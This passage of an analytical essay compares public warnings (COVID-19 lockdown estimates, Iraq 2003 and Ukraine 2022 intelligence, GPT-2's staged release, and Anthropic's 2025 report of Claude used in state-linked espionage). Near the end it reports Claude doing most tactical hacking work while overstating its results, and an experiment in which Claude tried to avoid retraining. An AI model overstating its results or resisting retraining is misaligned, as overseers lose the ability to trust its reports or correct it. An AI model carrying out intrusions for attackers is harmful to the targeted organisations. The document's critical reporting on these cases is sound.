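Some people now treat a warning as evidence of a plot. *Misinformation in Social Media Narratives on Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza*, a study of Facebook and Instagram posts, found users citing a former CDC director's warnings about bird flu as proof that someone was planning a pandemic. The study looked at misleading posts, so it does not show how many people think this way. A record of accurate forecasts would not persuade these people, because they would take an accurate warning as further proof of a plot.

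### COVID-19: three million deaths that did not happen

COVID-19 was a real threat, and the dispute is over how many deaths governments prevented by closing schools, banning public events and ordering people to stay at home. Answering that requires estimating how many people would have died without these measures. The best-known estimate, from Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues' *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), is that the measures had prevented 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May 2020, with a range of 2.8 million to 3.5 million.

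They started from recorded deaths. *A comparative analysis of the effects of containment policies* explains that researchers consider these more reliable than recorded cases. They worked out how many people must have caught the virus each day from assumptions about what share of infected people die and how long after infection. This gave them the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. An epidemic grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. In their model, the number could change only when a government introduced a measure, and by May it had fallen below 1 in all 11 countries. For the counterfactual, they ran the model again without the measures and compared the deaths.

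The estimate of lives saved depends heavily on the reproduction number assumed in the counterfactual, because infections multiply. If each infected person infects three others, one case leads to 729 new cases in the sixth round of transmission. If people become more careful on their own and each infects only 1.5 others, the sixth round has about 11. Both figures ignore immunity, which matters little early in an epidemic. A modest disagreement about how people would have behaved can therefore change the estimate by a large factor.

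Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), in a commentary on the paper, objected that the reproduction number falls automatically during an epidemic because fewer people remain to infect. This is true, but the effect was probably small in the spring of 2020. Flaxman and colleagues estimated that only 3% to 4% of people in the 11 countries had caught the virus by early May. In a simple model, that would lower a reproduction number of 3 to about 2.9, still far above 1. That estimate of infections depends on an assumed death rate, but a national antibody survey in Spain, one of the worst-hit countries, found that only about 5% of people had been infected.

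A more serious problem is that people also change their behavior without orders, as Stokes, Turner and colleagues (2022) note in *The relative effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on wave one Covid-19 mortality*. Many people would have stayed at home once they saw hospitals filling up. Flaxman and colleagues acknowledged that their counterfactual probably had too many deaths for this reason. They added that it could also have too few, because it left out people who would have died when hospitals ran out of room. The simulations of a world without ozone controls have a similar weakness, but their chemistry does not depend on what people decide.

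It is also hard to tell which measures worked, because most governments introduced several within a few days of each other, and at about the same time as their neighbors. Mader and Rüttenauer (2022), in *The Effects of Non-pharmaceutical Interventions on COVID-19 Mortality*, say that this makes robust estimates from the first wave difficult. Flaxman and colleagues at Imperial College London credited lockdowns with cutting transmission by 81% and said they could not separate the effects of the other measures. Chin, Ioannidis and colleagues (2021), in *Effect estimates of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions are non-robust and highly model-dependent*, then applied another Imperial model to European data. This model used data on people's movements instead of the dates of government measures. It indicated that lockdowns had little or no benefit, because transmission had already fallen a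 long way by the time they began.

Lockdowns may still have helped. If people stayed at home partly because they expected an order, or because the government had closed their workplace a week earlier, the movement data understate what governments achieved. Even so, two defensible models produced very different results for the same spring.

The published range of 2.8 million to 3.5 million lives saved covers only the uncertainty within one model, not the possibility that the model's assumptions are wrong. Few people who read that a study had found 3.1 million lives saved would have known this. According to *The coronavirus response*, the Belgian government used the research in court to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

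A number like this can't settle a public argument, because people can agree on the recorded deaths and disagree about what others would have done without a lockdown. When supporters of lockdowns cite the 3.1 million, opponents can reply that nearly everyone would have stayed at home anyway. Skeptics also had a reason to distrust the Imperial team, whose earlier forecast had helped persuade the British government to impose a lockdown. The estimate would have been harder to dismiss if the headline had given a separate figure for each of several assumptions about voluntary caution. Readers could then have seen whether the measures looked worthwhile under the assumption they found most believable.

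### Does candor cost trust?

The officials who kept quiet about the expected deaths in 1976 feared that the truth would put people off vaccination, and experiments suggest they were partly right. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) gave more than 13,000 Americans and Danes descriptions of a vaccine that were either vague and reassuring or open about its good or bad features. People who read about bad features were less willing to take the vaccine but trusted the health authorities more. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to be vaccinated, and it lowered trust and made conspiracy theories more popular.

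Admitting uncertainty seems to reduce trust less than admitting bad news does. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Readers who saw a number with its uncertainty trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Most of this loss came from verbal statements, such as saying the true figure could be higher or lower. Numerical ranges reduced trust little or not at all.

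These experiments measured what people thought just after reading a short text, so they cannot show whether that trust would last through a year without the predicted harm, or through hostile press coverage. They are still a better guide than the instinct to reassure. An AI company that says "our test may overstate the danger, and here is the range" will probably lose little trust.

In February 1977, at the end of the 1976 program, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, had to decide whether to release a vaccine against both swine influenza and another strain. He invited outside experts to debate it in front of the press and television cameras, then followed their advice to release it for people at high risk. The *Washington Post* praised the "wide-open way" he had made the decision. Openness was probably not the only reason for the good reception, because the decision was much smaller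 and safer than Ford's.

### Rewards for preparing

Officials also have to think about elections, in which voters reward disaster relief but not preparedness. Spending has followed the same pattern: according to *Why are Americans reluctant to invest in disaster preparedness?* (2021), 3% of US federal disaster spending between 1985 and 2010 went to preparedness and the rest to relief. If Healy and Malhotra are right that each dollar of preparedness saves about $15, the $3 of every $100 spent on preparedness prevented about $45 of damage. Moving another $3 from relief to preparedness might prevent nearly as much again, though the return would fall as governments used up the best projects.

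This research covers natural disasters such as floods and storms, and the politics of a new virus can be very different. In 1976 Mathews thought the government had no choice once it had heard the warning. He told Neustadt and Fineberg that no one could face the voters after a pandemic and explain that the odds had seemed too low to bother. One of Sencer's colleagues similarly feared that if the vaccine were stockpiled, people would hear "they made the vaccine, they put it in the refrigerator" and conclude that the government had done nothing.

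Politicians have little to gain from preparing in quiet years and a lot to lose if they hold back after a specific warning, so they are likely to do too little for a long time and then too much at once. Publishing the conditions for starting vaccination would make it safer for them to stockpile vaccine without using it yet, because voters would know in advance why it was being stored and when it would be used.

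## Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine in 2022: warnings drawn from secret intelligence

Health officials can publish almost everything they know about a virus without helping it, but a government that warns about a hostile state has to assume that the state will read the warning and work out where the evidence came from. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to justify breaking off relations with Moscow. The Soviet government changed its codes, and for the next two decades Britain could read far less of Moscow's sensitive diplomatic traffic. *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) adds that British codebreakers told new recruits the story as a lesson about indiscreet politicians.

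Secrecy can also hide a mistake. The US and British governments asked the world to believe secret intelligence about Iraq in 2003 and about Ukraine in the winter of 2021–22. They were wrong about Iraq and right about Ukraine, even though the main speech on Iraq showed the public more evidence than many of the statements on Ukraine did.

### What Powell showed, and what he had not seen

On February 5, 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons from UN inspectors. He presented tapes and satellite photos, some of them previously highly classified, and called the evidence "irrefutable and undeniable" (Gollust, 2003, *U-N / Powell / Iraq*, Voice of America). According to RFE/RL, his main claims included the existence of a chemical munitions plant and mobile laboratories for biological weapons.

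The evidence for these claims varied. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) describes satellite photos of trucks that Powell said were removing material from suspect sites days before inspectors arrived. The photos could show the trucks but not what was in them. For the mobile laboratories, Powell offered defectors' accounts and artists' drawings.

The audience could not see who the defectors were or how far US agencies trusted them. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the main source for the laboratories was one informant, code-named Curveball. Curveball was also the main source for Powell's story that 12 Iraqis had died in an accident at one of them. Inspectors never found the laboratories. The agencies' joint assessment of October 2002, which stated that Iraq had biological weapons, also relied almost entirely on Curveball, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts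 Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Drumheller and Monaghan reproduce a finding that the Defense Intelligence Agency's human intelligence service had not even tried to validate the informant's reports.

The commission found that nobody had told Powell about the doubts. The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a ‘Curveball’* says the commission also described a phone call the night before the speech, in which a senior CIA official warned the agency's director, George Tenet, not to rely on Curveball. Tenet sat behind Powell during the speech. People who believed Powell because he had seen the secret evidence were trusting a summary by other people. The same can happen when an AI company's chief executive vouches for a confidential test, so it helps to know whether the executive has read the results or only heard about them.

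The agencies' doubts also did not reach the public. The Arms Control Association points out that their 2002 assessment contained many qualifiers, but the president and other officials made definite statements. The commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraqi weapons, and said they had failed to make clear how much those judgments rested on assumptions. It found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence, but it did not examine how politicians used that evidence. In Britain, the 2004 Butler Report called for careful explanations of what intelligence can and cannot establish, and for a clearer line between assessing evidence and arguing for a policy.

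China, Russia and France responded to the speech by asking for more time for inspections. This was a reasonable answer to a warning from hidden sources, because inspectors could visit the sites without knowing who had identified them. The United States and its allies invaded the following month.

### Releasing intelligence about Russia

In the fall of 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine, and US and British agencies concluded that it might be preparing a full invasion. When Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea in 2014, US intelligence officials had stopped the White House from revealing what it knew. This time President Biden ordered them to share as much intelligence as they could with allies and release some of it to the public.

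*Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College study, describes how US officials cleared secret intelligence for release before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. A team from several agencies picked out information whose release might disrupt Russian plans or propaganda. Intelligence specialists then decided which parts could go to allies or the public, and held back anything that would reveal how the information was obtained. Each agency could object before a release. The process could be quick. Two days before the invasion, an official took 15 minutes to clear a warning for Ukraine's foreign minister, who was still in the building after a meeting.

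Officials made the first public release by deliberately leaking a declassified document and a map with satellite photos to *The Washington Post*, which reported on them on December 3. More releases followed, and the main ones have a mixed record.

| Date | What US or British officials made public | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 3 | Russia was planning an attack from several directions in early 2022, with up to 175,000 troops | Russia attacked on three fronts on February 24 |
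| January 14 | Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack in eastern Ukraine as a pretext | Russia blamed Ukraine for staged incidents in February, including a car bombing |
| From January 20 | Russia was lining up Ukrainians to run the country | Never tested, because Russia did not capture Kyiv |
| January 28 | Russia was building field hospitals and storing blood | Consistent with the invasion |
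| February 3 | Russia might film a fake Ukrainian atrocity | No video on that scale came out |
| February 11 | An invasion could begin "any day now" | It began 13 days later |

The blood Russia stockpiled near the border was particularly telling, because donated blood keeps for only a few weeks and an army that is bluffing has little reason to put it there.

Officials choose what to declassify, so the public cannot tell how much evidence points the other way. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, some evidence did. US analysts were puzzled that Moscow had not told its field commanders about the war plans, and that troops arriving near the border did not seem to know they might be about to fight. It turned out that Putin had kept the plan from nearly everyone. An outsider who knew only about the troops and the blood supplies would have been right to expect an invasion, but too confident.

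### A reporter asks for the evidence

On February 3, 2022, State Department spokesperson Ned Price told reporters that Russia might make a propaganda video with fake explosions, corpses and actors playing mourners. He called it "one possible option" that Russia was considering (State Department, 2022 transcript). Matthew Lee of the Associated Press asked for the evidence, and Price replied that it was declassified intelligence. When Lee asked where it was, Price said "I just delivered it" and offered a printout of the opening remarks. Lee answered, "That's not evidence" (The Daily Wire, *Reporter Shreds Biden Official Over Russian Claims In Viral Video*). He also said, "I remember WMDs in Iraq" (Progressive Hub, 2022).

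Lee was right that Price had declassified a conclusion and called it evidence. The government had good reason to withhold the evidence itself, since Russia could have used it to find the source. But Price went on to suggest that people who doubted the US and British governments could "find solace in information that the Russians are putting out" (Michigan Public, *U.S. says Russia is planning a staged attack in Ukraine*, 2022). That treated a fair question as a sign of disloyalty. He could have said plainly that the evidence had to stay secret, and then named the people outside the administration who had seen it.

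Britain said publicly that its own analysis agreed. This added some support, but less than it seemed to, because Britain had already seen most of what the United States had collected, and two governments that read the same intercepts can make the same mistake.

The words "one possible option" were also a problem because they fit any outcome. If the video did not appear, Russia might have chosen another option or dropped the plan because of the publicity.

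### Why allies and Ukraine doubted the warning

Allied governments saw much more of the intelligence than reporters did. Their access was somewhat like that of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and has read passages that AI companies redact from their public reports. Many allies still did not believe the warning that Russia would invade Ukraine. When Avril Haines, the US director of national intelligence, briefed NATO's intelligence chiefs in November 2021, some immediately dismissed the possibility of an invasion.

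Iraq was one reason for the distrust of US and British warnings that Russia would invade Ukraine. *The Phone Call* (Taipei Times, 2026), a reprint of Shaun Walker's *Guardian* investigation based on more than 100 interviews, quotes a European foreign minister who told the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, "I'm old enough to remember 2003". The minister had believed the Americans then, and now they were again hiding the origin of their most sensitive material and saying, in the minister's words, "You have to take our word for it". John Foreman, the British defense attaché in Moscow at the time, called the reluctance to trust the two governments "definitely a legacy of Iraq".

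But more evidence might not have helped. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Americans had not held back anything that would have changed the allies' minds. Sullivan had an interest in saying so, but Etienne de Poncins, France's ambassador to Ukraine, gave a similar account. He said the French had the same information about the troops but disagreed about "what was in Putin's head".

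The French and Germans thought an invasion would fail, and that Putin would see this and not try. Russian planners expected only 10% of Ukrainians to resist, but that was still 4 million people, far too many for the force at the border. The French and Germans were right that the plan was bad, but they wrongly assumed that Putin knew it.

French officials doubted US intelligence about Iraq in 2003 and turned out to be right. When they doubted it again over Ukraine in 2022, they were wrong, and the head of French military intelligence lost his job. A general habit of trusting or distrusting US intelligence would have failed in one of the two cases.

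Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had a further reason for doubt because he feared that talk of war would cause panic and wreck the economy without Russia firing a shot. In January he told Ukrainians to stay calm and not to rush out for food and matches. Under the cost-loss rule, a leader who expects a precaution to do this much harm needs a higher probability of war before taking it. Zelensky also seems not to have believed the Americans. He remained unconvinced even by a recording, intercepted by Ukraine's own border guards, of a Chechen commander saying that his men would soon be in Kyiv.

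Ukrainians still disagree about whether the government waited too long, and neither side can prove what would have happened if it had acted sooner. Valery Zaluzhny, who commanded the armed forces, says that the government should have declared martial law by February at the latest and that poor preparation badly hurt the country. A general in military intelligence told *The Guardian* that a public alarm would have made millions flee and that Ukraine would probably have fallen.

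Late in 2021, after about a month of briefings, NATO's members accepted that they could disagree about the intelligence and still start planning in case it was accurate. If it was wrong, they would lose some time. This is a useful example for AI warnings, because people who disagree about whether a model is dangerous can often agree on a precaution that takes little time or money.

Russian forces attacked at about 4 a.m. on February 24. Missiles woke the French ambassador. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, had flown into Kyiv the evening before for meetings, and Polish intelligence had to help get him out.

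### Why the Ukraine warning deserved more belief

The two claims rested on very different sources, but outsiders could not easily see this. The claim about Iraq's mobile laboratories depended heavily on one unvalidated informant. The claim about Ukraine drew on satellite images, intercepted communications and signs of Russian preparations inside Ukraine, so one bad source could not have accounted for all of it. Several people who saw the material said that little of it came from human sources. A government could state publicly how many independent kinds of source support a claim without naming any of them, and an AI company could do the same for its tests.

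Outsiders could check part of the Ukraine warning. Commercial satellites photographed the buildup, people posted videos of troop movements online, and independent analysts compared this evidence with official statements. The same analysts later exposed several of Russia's staged incidents with little help from governments. Dylan and Maguire argue that such public sources make a claim more believable and are safer to cite than secret ones. But the images could show only that Russia was able to invade, not whether Putin had decided to, which is why the French could look at them and expect a bluff. Outsiders have no comparable way to observe an unreleased AI model.

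Officials also gave a rough date for the attack on Ukraine. They said in December that it might come early in 2022, so the public learned in less than three months whether they were right. The claims about Iraq described hidden objects, so a failed search could always be explained by saying that Iraq had hidden them well.

US and British agencies correctly predicted the invasion but misjudged how the war would go. Officials expected Russia to take Kyiv within weeks, partly because they relied too much on Russia's own estimates of its strength. That expectation had consequences before the invasion. Ukraine's defense minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, recalls asking the Pentagon for better weapons in November 2021 and being firmly refused. He compared it to pitying a neighbor who is about to die of cancer but not buying them expensive medicine. A warning about AI can similarly be right about what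 a model can do and wrong about what will happen next, so listeners should judge the two claims separately.

### The paradox of warning

Unlike a storm, an attacker can respond to a warning. One who learns that the victim is ready may call off the attack, so the warning succeeds but the forecast looks wrong. Intelligence scholars call this the "paradox of warning". Dylan and Maguire call it a self-negating prophecy and give the example of Kuwait in 1961. British intelligence believed that Iraq was about to attack, Britain sent troops, and no attack came. Anyone without access to Iraqi decisions could say either that the troops had deterred an invasion or that Iraq had never planned one.

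This is the preparedness paradox with an opponent who makes choices, and it makes the counterfactual harder to estimate. Researchers can model an atmosphere full of CFCs, but not what a secretive leader would have done if nobody had spoken. (Some writers use the phrase differently. In The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, the "warning paradox" is that institutions often fail to act on correct warnings.)

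Russia did not invade Ukraine on the dates predicted in February 2022, and there are several possible explanations. On February 10, US agencies told the White House to expect an attack around February 16 or 17. Jones says officials publicly gave a date, switched to a vaguer range when it passed, and finally stopped giving dates, which led to talk of crying wolf. The intelligence may have been wrong about the date, or Putin may not have decided yet. He may also have waited for the Beijing Winter Olympics to end on February 20, as China had reportedly asked, or the publicity may have disrupted his plans.

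Blinken was convinced that public exposure had delayed the invasion, and Jones agrees. The evidence is thin. US officials said that intercepts showed Russian officers worrying about the leaks, but the public has not seen the intercepts, and such worry would not prove that the invasion was delayed. Dylan and Maguire are more cautious and leave the question to future historians with access to Russian records. Their position is better, since the Olympics explain the timing at least as well.

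The same uncertainty applies to the staged video. US officials said they were publishing the plan in the hope of stopping it, which meant giving up their best chance of being proved right. As in the earlier Bayes example, a quiet outcome after an effective precaution is very weak evidence about whether the danger was real. Officials could have posted a cryptographic commitment to a fuller account and opened it years later, once the source was safe, to show that they had not invented the details afterward.

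Publicity could also have made war more likely. Zelensky's advisers worried that the predictions might start one, and Dylan and Maguire ask whether Putin could still have backed down without losing face. Some CIA analysts think Putin probably decided to invade in the first half of 2020, well before the releases began. If they are right, publicity did not cause the invasion and had little chance of preventing it.

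### Does publishing intelligence work?

Analysts mostly agree that the releases helped to unite Ukraine's supporters but failed to stop the war. Riemer (2022), in *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine*, reached both conclusions a month after the invasion. Todd Helmus, a disinformation researcher at the RAND Corporation, argued in ABC News' *Preemptive, public US strikes winning intelligence war with Russia* that a convincing staged attack could have divided Western countries, and that exposing the plans denied Russia that chance. This is plausible, but other things also united the allies, above all the invasion itself.

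They are less sure that the method will work elsewhere. The Diplomat (2022) says it needs high-quality intelligence, broadly correct assumptions, modest expectations and a manageable risk to sources. NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defense ministry, argues that the releases built on eight years of security cooperation after Russia seized Crimea, and warns against assuming that other conflicts will offer the same conditions. Jones expects governments to keep using public disclosure but not to make it routine, because an opponent learns from each release where to look for a leak. Burton Gerber, a former head of the CIA's Soviet division, also warned shortly before the invasion that Putin might plant false threats for the Americans to publish.

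The accurate warning about Ukraine repaired some of the damage from Iraq. US officials told *The Guardian* that many allied services came to respect the CIA more and wanted to work with it more closely. That recovery took nineteen years and an invasion that everyone could see. AI companies can hope for a similar public test when they warn about a software flaw they will later describe, but they will have to earn trust some other way when they warn about a catastrophe they are trying to prevent.

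## GPT-2 and the 2025 espionage report: AI warnings outsiders could not check

Russia's invasion of Ukraine confirmed the warnings from US and British intelligence. Two well-known AI warnings never got such a clear test. In February 2019, OpenAI warned that people might misuse its new text generator, GPT-2, and withheld the full version, but no such misuse became visible. In November 2025, Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used its model, Claude, for spying, but it published too little for outsiders to confirm this.

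### Releasing GPT-2 in stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. Given an opening line, it could continue the text for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it took a few tries to get a good passage, and GPT-2 sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or fakes, and produce spam and phishing messages. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an experiment and said "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI accepted that other researchers could build their own copies. It hoped to limit how many did so at first, to give people time to discuss the consequences,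 and promised to return to the subject in six months.

The versions differed in their number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training.

| 2019 | Version released | Other developments |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI withholds three larger versions |
| May | 355 million | Selected partners get the two largest versions |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups have replicated GPT-2 |
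| November | 1.5 billion, the full model | Others have already released larger models |

OpenAI's follow-up gave some support to both sides. In August it reported on a study in which Cornell University researchers showed people news stories that GPT-2 had written and a person had selected. In one group, 72% found the stories credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. But in November OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no actual cases.

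This finding is weaker than it sounds, because machine-written text is hard to spot and a spammer who used GPT-2 in 2019 could easily have gone unnoticed. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. Suppose it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and that one post in a hundred came from GPT-2. Out of 100,000 posts, it would correctly flag 950 and wrongly flag 4,950, so 84% of its alarms would be false. OpenAI said that the detector was not accurate enough to use alone, and that the company could not be aware of all threats.

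OpenAI also explained that it was willing to release the full model because people gave its text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely more than the 6.72 for the version that was already public. That is a sensible argument for a single release, but if a company compares each version only with the last one, small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

### Publicity stunt or rehearsal

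MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that some AI researchers thought withholding GPT-2 was a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop methods behind such models, described the academic reaction as largely negative. His *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) summarized the critics as saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to get attention. Although GPT-2 was mainly a larger version of an earlier model, Howard thought the first complaint missed the point because the model's results stunned ordinary people.

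Howard took more seriously the objection that secrecy might hurt defenders more than attackers. Howard estimated that training a similar model would cost about $100,000, which a government running a disinformation campaign could easily pay but many of the small groups that might study or counter such a campaign could not. But Howard also expected a replication to take at least a couple of months, which would give people some time to prepare, as coordinated disclosure does for a software flaw. Howard did not reach a verdict. OpenAI partly met the objection by giving four research organizations access to the full model, but everyone else had to wait.

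The staged release also makes sense as practice, since it is better to rehearse with a weak model than with one that can do serious damage. In November OpenAI called it a "test case" for developers of future powerful models, and said this was why it had kept to its plan after others released larger models. At least two other groups, the company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, held back their own large models in a similar way. Companies have since faced the same choice with far more capable models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from the public in 2026 because of its hacking ability.

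This is also the argument for warning about dangers while they are still small, and it has the same drawback. If the audience mistakes a rehearsal for a real warning, whoever issued it can lose credibility.

### Was OpenAI crying wolf?

OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement listed possible misuses, mentioned no catastrophe and admitted doubt. It did not contain the words "too dangerous", although people who use GPT-2 as an example of crying wolf often say that OpenAI called it too dangerous to release. By August, MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI had held the model back because it was "so good at generating fake news". OpenAI is partly responsible for how its warning was retold, because refusing to release a model makes a stronger impression than caveats do. The refusal also did little to show that the company was sincere, since OpenAI was not selling GPT-2 and gave up no sales by withholding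 it.

It is unfair, then, to cite GPT-2 as a failed prediction of disaster. It may still be a false alarm in the neutral sense, since nobody had found the misuse that OpenAI feared. Once the full model was public, no precaution could explain an absence of misuse, so a careful search a year later would have been a better test than the finding OpenAI published with the model.

Some of the misuse OpenAI feared appeared later, with better models. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the company saw people in March 2025 using its chatbot to try to write phishing messages and malicious software (CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). So OpenAI was worried about a real kind of harm, but the later misuse does not show that withholding GPT-2 for nine months prevented any of it.

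### The search for failed predictions

The charge of crying wolf extends well beyond GPT-2. At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount safety advocates' predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". A prediction of catastrophe has clearly failed only if it included a date that has now passed.

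In early 2025 a supporter of AI safety work looked for such predictions. The writer collected posts and articles making the accusation, but none cited an example, so the writer asked for examples on Twitter and again got none. The search was not thorough, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the writer's followers leaned toward the same side of the debate. It may well have missed some failed predictions, but a critic with a good example had every reason to share it.

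The usual examples turn out to be several different things.

| Source | Warning or proposal | Has a deadline passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 | AI companies should pause for six months | No, it was a policy proposal |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | The risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | No date given |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, 2023 | AI will be smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | No, the period is 2028 to 2043 |
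| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI safety writer | AI that improves itself could quickly overpower humanity | No, Yudkowsky declines to give dates |
| The Future Society, a nonprofit, 2023 | Strict rules for models above a fairly low threshold | No, but people were already using such models |
| StopAI, a protest group | Models above the same threshold risk causing extinction | No date given, but no such model has done so |

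The Future Society's proposal is one of the critics' better examples. The group proposed outside audits, strict security and possible withdrawal for models trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations. It said these models could threaten human existence if they were seriously misaligned, meaning that their goals conflicted badly with what people want. But Meta had released Llama 2 for anyone to download the summer before, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that its largest version was above that threshold.

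Defenders rightly reply that proposing a rule is different from predicting a disaster. But under the cost-loss rule, anyone who demands an expensive precaution implies that the risk is above some minimum. When the possible loss is human extinction, that minimum can be tiny, so a few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the risk is below it. Those years do suggest that the nonprofit had a poor idea of where the danger would begin.

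StopAI's warning comes closest to a plain false alarm. Critics recall that its website said any model trained with more than 10²³ operations could cause extinction, and demanded that companies delete all such models. They say the group later removed the passage. The writer could not verify this but did not find it surprising.

Warnings can also be exaggerated. After researchers reported an experiment in which Claude sometimes tried to avoid retraining, a popular social media account told its followers that Claude had tried to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and that they and everyone they loved "might be dead soon". One of the researchers complained that the post implied a real escape attempt outside the laboratory. Others thought the post was a fair summary, but a reader who didn't know the researchers had set up the situation would have badly misjudged the evidence.

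Hinton's forecast is more useful than a warning without a date because people will eventually be able to check it. The writer argued that nobody could fairly accuse Hinton of crying wolf before 2043, which is too generous. If Hinton considered every year from 2028 to 2043 equally likely, a third of the probability would fall before 2033, and each year without smarter-than-human AI should lower confidence in the forecast a little. The forecast is also about what AI will be able to do, so it could come true without any catastrophe.

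The writer did set a deadline for the whole movement, saying it will be fair to accuse advocates of crying wolf if no AI capable of overpowering humanity has appeared by about 2035. Another supporter worried in 2023 that people would have a much shorter deadline in mind, and that by 2028 the 2023 talk of extinction would look silly just as the real danger was growing. Some readers replied that AI would be so impressive by 2028 that few people would laugh, and its rapid progress since has so far supported them.

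### What Anthropic said about the spies

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic said it had detected in mid-September. The company said it spent the next ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying the organizations affected. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the report, the hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into "a handful".

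The espionage campaign made news because of Claude's share of the work. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The company believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mostly without human intervention.

Anthropic also included details that made the attack look less impressive, which a company that only wanted to frighten people could have left out. Claude often overstated its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check everything.

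Anthropic was less careful in the shorter public version, where it said that AI had performed 80% to 90% of "the campaign", without the word "tactical". The omission matters because, as Klein told CyberScoop, the hardest part was building the system that directed Claude, and people did that. Suppose the hacking would have taken 100 days of human labor, of which Claude did 85, and people spent another 50 days building the system. Claude's share of the whole campaign would then be 57%. Anthropic also said at first in the public version that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second", but corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

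### Evidence that only partners received

Security companies that report an attack usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as the computers and tools the attackers used. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that other organizations can search their own systems for these traces to find out whether they were victims too. Anthropic published none, so defenders could not run this search and outsiders had nothing to check.

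Anthropic's critics could compare its report with one from the security company Volexity. A month earlier, Volexity had reported that another group, believed to have links to China, was using AI in its operations. Unlike Anthropic, Volexity published indicators, as The Stack pointed out. Volexity also explained that no single piece of evidence could prove the use of AI, and described the pattern that had persuaded it.

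Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but said that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that the hackers' techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Logan Graham, who runs Anthropic's team for testing dangerous capabilities, later conceded to Congress that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new techniques and said that the change was in speed and scale (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). His preliminary estimate was that one person with Claude had done the work of a ten-person team.

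Other criticisms were weaker. Dan Tentler, a security executive quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, refused to believe that attackers could get results from these models that nobody else could. But Anthropic had not described unusual success. It had said that Claude made frequent mistakes and that most of the break-ins failed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Meta released open models, so it had a stake too, and neither company's interests are evidence of whether the attack took place.

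The claim about China is particularly hard to judge. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behavior of earlier Chinese state hackers, a list of targets that would suit Chinese intelligence, and the hackers' schedule, which followed office hours with weekends and a Chinese holiday off. Plenty of people who do not work for the Chinese state keep the same hours, so the schedule proves little by itself. Klein said there was more evidence but some of it had to stay secret, which left outsiders to rely largely on guesses. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American model whose owner could catch them, and guessed that they might have wanted attention.

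Anthropic did share indicators privately. Klein told CyberScoop that technology companies, research laboratories and others with information-sharing agreements had received them, but that they were "just not something that we wanted to share with the general public". His quoted remark does not include a reason. Publishing indicators can show attackers how they were caught, but these attackers already knew Anthropic had banned their accounts. Private sharing protected the partners, but a small company without an agreement could not check whether it had been a victim.

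### One source, many repetitions

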